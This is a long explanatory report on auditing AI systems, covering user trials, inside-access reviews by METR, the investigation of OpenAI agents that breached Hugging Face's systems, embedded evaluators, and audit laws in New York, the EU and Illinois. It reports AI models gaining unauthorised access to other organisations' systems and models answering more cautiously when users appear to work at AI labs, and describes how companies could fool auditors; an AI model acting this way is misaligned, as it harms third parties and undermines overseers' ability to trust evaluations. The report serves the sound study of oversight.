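Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but concluded that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations" because its independence was "independence by permission from Meta". He discussed this in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Meta had helped shape the questions, methods and workflow. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner also said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Because the first papers get the most attention, a company can influence public opinion this way without changing a result.

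Other evidence favours Meta. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner, the project's observer, found that Meta had mostly kept its promises. Outsiders also could not have run these experiments without the company. But the promises covered only this project. Meta left a separate deactivation study unpublished, and the academics could not require another round after 2020. Wagner also held his role at Meta's invitation.

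### Money, data and control over publication

The studies divided these powers differently.

| Study | Who paid | Who held the data | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial | OpenAI paid participants | OpenAI, which removed personal details before passing records to MIT | OpenAI and MIT staff wrote it together; the paper states no veto rule |
| Stanford-led deactivation trial | Stanford, the US National Science Foundation and an OpenAI grant | The researchers | The researchers; OpenAI had no role |
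| METR's two experiments | METR paid the developers | METR, which released the data | METR |
| Swedish mammography trial | A cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government | The trial's researchers | The researchers; no company veto reported |
| Meta election studies | Meta paid for data collection; the academics took no pay from it | Meta and NORC | The academics and Meta's researchers; Meta had no veto |

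CloudResearch, which recruited the participants, reports in *OpenAI's 28-Day Study on Connect* that OpenAI paid each of them $100. Zhao and colleagues also used OpenAI's money to pay participants, but they had decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and could block the chatbot without the company's help. The academics in the Meta project took no money from the company, but they could not have altered any feeds without its staff. An experiment that outsiders can run alone is therefore harder for a developer to stop, even if the developer pays part of the cost.

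### How far the results apply

People who join these trials differ from other users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too dependent on it to stop for that amount. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, about 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, barely more than the required five, so the trial provides little evidence about people who choose to talk to it for hours.

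The trials were also short. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, so its effects may build up over time. But people chose when to start using it, and those who started early may differ in other ways. Developers could test longer periods by withholding a new feature from a small random group of users for a year, provided those users consent and the feature isn't a safety measure.

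By the time results appear, the system may have changed. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian data and found that the newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. In the Swedish trial, that score sent an image to two radiologists, so installing the update changes which women get a second reading. A hospital that installs it may not need another trial of 100,000 women, but it should at least check how the new scores divide images between single and double reading and whether interval cancers rise.

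In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger takes this objection further. He argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate the studies, so regulators should require companies to measure and disclose their own effects. This could produce evidence sooner, but companies would need to run similar experiments, and someone independent would have to check them.

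Most trials also miss effects on people outside them. When Zhao's participants turned to relatives and colleagues for help, the trial did not measure whether those people enjoyed the contact or resented the interruption. Changing one person's Facebook feed leaves their friends' feeds as they were, so it can't show how changing everyone's feed would affect politics.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by assigning whole groups, such as schools or offices. People in the same group tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information:

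**increase in sample size = 1 + (people per group − 1) × similarity within groups**

With classes of 30 and an intraclass correlation (the similarity between pupils in the same class) of 0.05, the required sample is 2.45 times as large. A trial that needed 1,570 pupils in each arm would need about 3,850, or 128 classes.

### Whether such experiments count as audits

These studies could be considered research rather than audits. Researchers estimate answers to general questions, such as whether AI assistants make people lonely, while an auditor examines a particular system and reaches a conclusion that someone can act on. Zhao and colleagues blocked assistants made by many companies, so their result is not about ChatGPT alone. The OpenAI and MIT trial did examine one product, but it was not independent because OpenAI's staff helped to run it.

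The objection is right about those two trials, but experiments can still be a method of auditing. The Swedish trial compared a specific version of a program, used in a specific way, with existing practice, using a margin fixed in advance. If a health authority had commissioned the same trial, with the same calculations, to decide whether to keep the software, it would have been an audit of effects.

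An auditor doesn't always have to run a new trial. If a good trial already exists, the auditor can check whether the local system is the same version as the one tested, serves similar people and leaves staff with the same tasks. Where these conditions differ, a staggered rollout may let the auditor compare sites that have the system with sites still waiting for it, but whoever commissions the audit has to plan for this before every site has the system.

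## Reviews by auditors with access inside the developer

Some facts about a deployed system, such as which version was running on a given day and what staff did after an alarm, exist only in company records. An auditor with inside access can examine those records and question the people who keep them.

### What inside access adds

Incident records list the failures a developer already knows about. To estimate how many it has missed, an auditor also needs data on its monitoring. Suppose a developer records 12 serious incidents in a month. Its monitor covers 60% of conversations, and when the auditor plants 50 test cases in those conversations, the monitor catches 25.

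**estimated incidents = recorded incidents / (share monitored × share caught) = 12 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 40**

This correction assumes that planted cases are as easy to catch as real ones and that incidents are as common in unmonitored conversations as in monitored ones. The auditor can test the second assumption by reading a sample of the unmonitored conversations. An outsider who saw only the 12 recorded incidents would have no basis for correcting that number.

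Preparing records for an auditor can also reveal new incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling files for METR found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

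Interviews can show whether staff follow written procedures. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. OpenAI's safety tools flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, but his chat history could not show whether anyone at the company saw the flags. An auditor could ask the staff responsible and check the log of who opened each alert.

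Inside access also lets an auditor confirm that the tested version is the one people use. A chatbot consists of a model, hidden instructions, filters and settings, and changing any of them can alter its behaviour. The auditor can compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the tested files and compare it with the hash of the files on the live servers. Companies often run several versions at once, so the auditor must check more than one server. If 5% of requests go to a different version, the auditor would need to trace 59 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of finding it.

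### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers of the models the company had in mid-July, including one it had not released. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk of a resulting catastrophe is low. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it already knows about.

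METR assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

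The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

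The conclusion depends on the model's limited capabilities, so it becomes less reliable as models get stronger and may not hold for Anthropic's next release. Anyone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers now know that the withheld examples count against the monitoring, but they can't judge how serious those examples are.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, so it relied partly on its own tests of the model. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

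In a further review in November, METR had much more access and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

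The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

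The auditor's greater access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

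### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three of them: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

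The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. The investigators received a much fuller dataset on their last visit, which greatly changed their understanding of the incident.

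The records included more than a million messages. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about half a second for each message, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. One of the models, OpenAI's Sol, had taken part in the incident. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. Auditors in this position can check a random sample of the AI's readings by hand. They could also give the same records to another developer's model, if confidentiality terms allow it.

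Investigators who are limited to certain dates and a fixed list of questions can give good evidence about events in the records they receive. They can't show that nothing similar happened outside those dates, and the fixed list makes it harder to follow up a problem they discover.

### What an auditor can claim at each assurance level

The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues make such limits explicit. Suppose a chatbot company states that its staff review every conversation flagged for suicide risk within an hour. An auditor who found no problems could make a different claim at each level:

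| Level | What the auditor could claim |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance | The flagging system works in tests, and the one-hour target is met if the company's statements are true |
| Moderate assurance | Internal records and staff interviews support the one-hour target, though sophisticated fraud remains possible |
| High assurance | Long-term oversight supports the target, with few of the company's statements taken on trust |
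| Very high assurance | The same, and the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a baseline for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They regard limited assurance as the peak of current practice. METR's October review does not reach that level, because the reviewers assessed a document and did not test a system. The Hugging Face investigators saw internal records, as auditors would for moderate assurance, but they had only days to work, and Brundage and colleagues would allow months.

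Auditors with inside access don't always see original records. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. If Anthropic had made a mistake in the scores, METR might not have found it.

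### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with other resources. They simulated audits in which they varied three things:

- **Access** is how much of the model's internal calculation the auditor can see. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the output. The next level adds the raw score behind it or, for a language model, the probabilities of the words. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
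- **Data** is the number of queries that the auditor can send to the model.
- **Compute** is processing power. In these experiments it was the size of the probe, a small neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the model.

For each combination of resources, the researchers trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. If many queries with little access worked as well as a few queries with deep access, an auditor could agree to less access in return for more queries.

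| Task | Models audited | Queries | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer, with modest help from data and compute |

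The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Because it compares averages, an auditor mainly needs more cases to estimate it precisely. With yes-or-no predictions, an approval rate near 50% and queries split equally between the groups, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√n for n queries. That is 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000.

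For lie detection, more access no longer always helped when the probes were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training data, although larger probes still did. A probe with access to more of a model's internals may learn patterns peculiar to the lies in its training set, so an auditor should test any lie detector on unfamiliar kinds of lie before relying on it.

The experiments show that resources can sometimes replace one another, but they don't show how much of one would make up for a lack of another in a real audit. The classifiers were small and used artificial data with five features. Training the probes also required the right answers, which a real auditor usually lacks. "Access" in the experiments meant access to model internals, whereas METR relied on documents and the Hugging Face investigators on logs. An auditor could not learn what staff did after an alert by running more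 queries. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to logs and documentation.

### How a company could supply misleading evidence

In the manipulation task, a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Suppose an auditor is testing hiring software for bias and submits a woman's CV. The company returns the score the software gave a man's CV with the same qualifications. Every score is a real output of the model, so nothing looks unusual, but the audit finds no gap even if the software is biased. Early hidden layers probably help expose the switch because they are close to the input and still carry traces of which CV the software processed.

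A company could mislead an auditor in simpler ways, for example by supplying a specially prepared version of the system, leaving a bad week out of a log sample or choosing which employees the auditor interviews. Auditors can protect themselves by running the model on their own equipment, drawing their own samples from the full log and picking their own interviewees.

Auditors can also send the same queries through both the official channel and ordinary user accounts. If the system fails on 5 of 500 queries through the official channel and 25 of 500 through ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditors would then have to find out what differs between the two.

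In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that the average effects were small, but that the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who tests a chatbot through an employee's account may therefore see more caution than the public does, even if the company has not tried to deceive the auditor.

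### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, ideally with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR staff such access in October 2026, a step towards its commitments under the White House accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine the confidential material and share their conclusions.

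OpenAI has started a more limited version. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes the arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

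The best argument for embedding auditors is that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover all of its uses or how staff respond to worrying behaviour. This limit also applies after release, because a company can change its monitoring without changing the model. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument, but the Hugging Face investigation supports its case. Investigators already familiar with OpenAI's records might have known on the first day that their dataset was incomplete.

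Evaluators who share an office with employees may find it harder to criticise them. Chiodo warns that evaluators make friends with the staff, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

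Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's team is using Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, so it needs the company's continued cooperation to do this work even if it takes no money from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding may achieve little if the findings do not affect the company's decisions.

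Using outside auditors as well would reduce these risks. An embedded team could examine the records and confirm which version is in use, while a separate team, unknown to the company, repeats some of its tests through ordinary accounts. Comparing the results would show whether the embedded team had become too lenient or had seen unusually good behaviour from the system. The outside team could not check findings based only on confidential documents, so a second team with inside access would have to review those.

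### Safety claims and effects on users

Embedded evaluators have so far concentrated on whether AI models might escape human control. All four parts of Apollo's pilot concern models that try to subvert their developer's safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assesses the risks from misaligned agents used inside the companies. These are serious questions, but a parent or a hospital can't learn from the answers how a product affects the people who use it.

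Questions about loss of control are also unusually hard to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims about such risks that an auditor could cleanly verify. More access can't fully solve either problem. Many claims about ordinary use are easier to test. For example, an evaluator inside OpenAI could take every teenager's account that had been linked to a parent's for at least a day, find the conversations that should have triggered an alert, and count how many did. This would settle much of the dispute between OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute.

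Brundage and colleagues would include social harms, such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, in every developer's audits. But they define an audit as checking a company's claims and practices, and a company can follow its procedures fully without making anyone safer. To measure whether parental alerts reduce self-harm, an embedded evaluator could ask the developer to release them to families in a random order and, with consent, compare teenagers whose families have the alerts with those whose families are still waiting. If the alerts were too important to delay, the evaluator could instead compare different wordings or advice to parents.

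## What legally required audits have produced

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies with the companies' permission. A few laws instead require companies to hire an outside auditor every year. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, so its law has the longest public record.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

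The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

**impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group**

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

**0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8**

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. With 100 men and 100 women, a ratio of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might treat the sexes equally or very unequally.

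Some tools give applicants a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 4% divided by 16%, or 0.25, but the employer would still publish the ratio of 1.

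The impact ratio describes how a tool behaves but doesn't measure its effect on hiring. Suppose a company's recruiters selected women at 0.7 times the rate of men before the company bought a tool with an impact ratio of 0.85. The tool may have reduced the disparity, but the audit wouldn't show this because the law doesn't require figures for human recruiters.

### How many employers posted audits

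For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
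|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

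Even trained searchers struggled to find the documents. Employers put them in page footers, FAQs and privacy notices, and students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages. Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection of the audits.

### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

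The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by the tool's score therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score and an interview equal weight does not. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

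Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". They list seven reasons why an employer might have no visible audit. It may:

- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and have decided not to publish it;
- have sent its notice to applicants by email or post;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

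An employer that posted no audit broke the law only if it used a covered tool. If all 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, the 14 that posted audits would put the compliance rate at 5%. If 100 did, the rate would be 14%, and if only those 14 did, it would be 100%. The 14 may not all have used covered tools either, because a cautious employer may publish an audit it doesn't need. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

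Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Without an audit, it is unclear whether the law protected that employer's New York applicants from biased software or denied them software that was fairer than the recruiters.

Some audits exist but remain private. Several auditing firms interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed its report from its website. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not respond to the researchers and may simply have stopped using the tool.

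### What the posted audits contain

Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them.

These results conflict less than they seem. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of the two has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, as in the first study, and the ratios are independent of one another, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The studies' samples also differ, and the small first sample may have contained mostly favourable reports.

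Missing data is a bigger problem. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could change a group's selection rate by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

**selected / (known + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)**

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Under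 the more realistic assumption that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% could be.

Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some cases auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores have no connection with sex or race, so a large enough test will make the tool appear fair whatever it really does. Test data could be of some use if auditors ran realistic CVs through the actual software, as in a paired test.

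Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives larger samples but can hide a bad result at one employer. If employer A contributes data on 900 men and 900 women and selects 50% of each, and employer B contributes data on 100 of each and selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94. Employer B's own ratio is 0.4. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

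Other faults make it difficult to follow a tool over time. The date the employer began using the tool was missing from 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Employers may have stopped using the other tools, or stopped complying with the law.

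Some of these faults come from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old ones, and a version number for each tool. These changes would make the audits easier to compare, but employers would still decide whether they needed an audit.

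### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. But the department relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential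 non-compliance, while the department had found one.

A gap that large suggests the department was missing cases it could have found. The gap doesn't establish a citywide rate, because 32 companies is a small group, one company may account for several instances, and all 17 instances are only potential breaches. The Comptroller's staff faced the same obstacle as the students. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had the most trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

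DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. DCI sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since required a study of how these tools affect employees. That study could address effects, which the yearly audits leave out.

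### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits, in addition to giving vetted researchers a route to platform data under Article 40. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that these audits cover compliance with the Act by "very large online platforms". Very large search engines must also be audited. The European Commission designates the services in both categories, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules began to apply to the first designated services in August 2023.

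Unlike a New York employer, a designated company can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, so outsiders can tell when an audit is missing.

Under Article 37, the company selects and pays the auditor. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each of the company's obligations and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

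A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 95% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would have only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of avoiding a negative opinion. A platform with one minor fault would get the same overall opinion as one with 20 serious faults, so readers need the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

The first reports appeared in November 2024. Companies must publish each report within three months of receiving it, but they may remove confidential information and details that could endanger security or harm users. They must also say how they will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why they won't.

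The Act comes closer to addressing effects than most audit laws because it requires platforms to assess risks to elections, children and mental health, among other things. The auditor judges whether the platform assessed and reduced those risks properly. That could involve reviewing experiments on users, but the auditor doesn't have to run experiments or calculate how much harm the platform caused.

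Chatbots don't clearly fit these categories. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A chatbot that searches the web could qualify as a search engine if the Commission designates it. An audit can also cover what a chatbot does within a larger designated service. For example, X is a designated platform, so an audit of X can cover the images Grok posts there, but X's designation doesn't extend to images people make privately in Grok's own app.

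### Illinois: a yearly audit of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California and New York regulate the same kind of company without requiring audits. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

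The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking.

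The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's main safety section, explain any significant departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. These requirements would prevent some of the gaps in New York's audit reports, a few of which did not name the auditor.

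The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The audit clause gives the state's attorney general and emergency agency access to the report "with redactions", so officials may see no more than the public does. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

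Illinois law requires a developer to write a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and auditors will examine its procedures to check whether it follows the framework and the law's other rules. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm companies' compliance "with their own standards". Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that answers more than 20% of a set of questions about biological weapons, and another sets its limit at 60%. If their models score 15% and 55%, both can pass the audit, although the second model is far more capable of helping someone build a weapon.

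The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. If a chatbot's bad medical advice injured 1,000 people one at a time, the harm would not meet this definition.

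Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general can pursue. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a smaller share for larger developers. The law's effect will therefore probably depend more on the embarrassment of a bad report than on the fine.

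NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so companies could not know how to comply. The objection has some merit, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any. But much of the work is checking whether a company did what it promised, which requires less new science than judging whether a model is safe. Legislators also left about 18 months between the signing and the first audits.

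OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of the Illinois, California and New York laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Developers will be able to comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois law if Illinois designates it as equivalent, but the federal law must require comparable outside audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", which would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers.

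### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but neither requires companies to be audited. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations". These are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They may take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and on terms that do not depend on the result.

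SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, also included assessments under an "advanced safety standard", which might have gone beyond legal compliance, but legislators removed that option. Recognised auditors will report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to report their findings.

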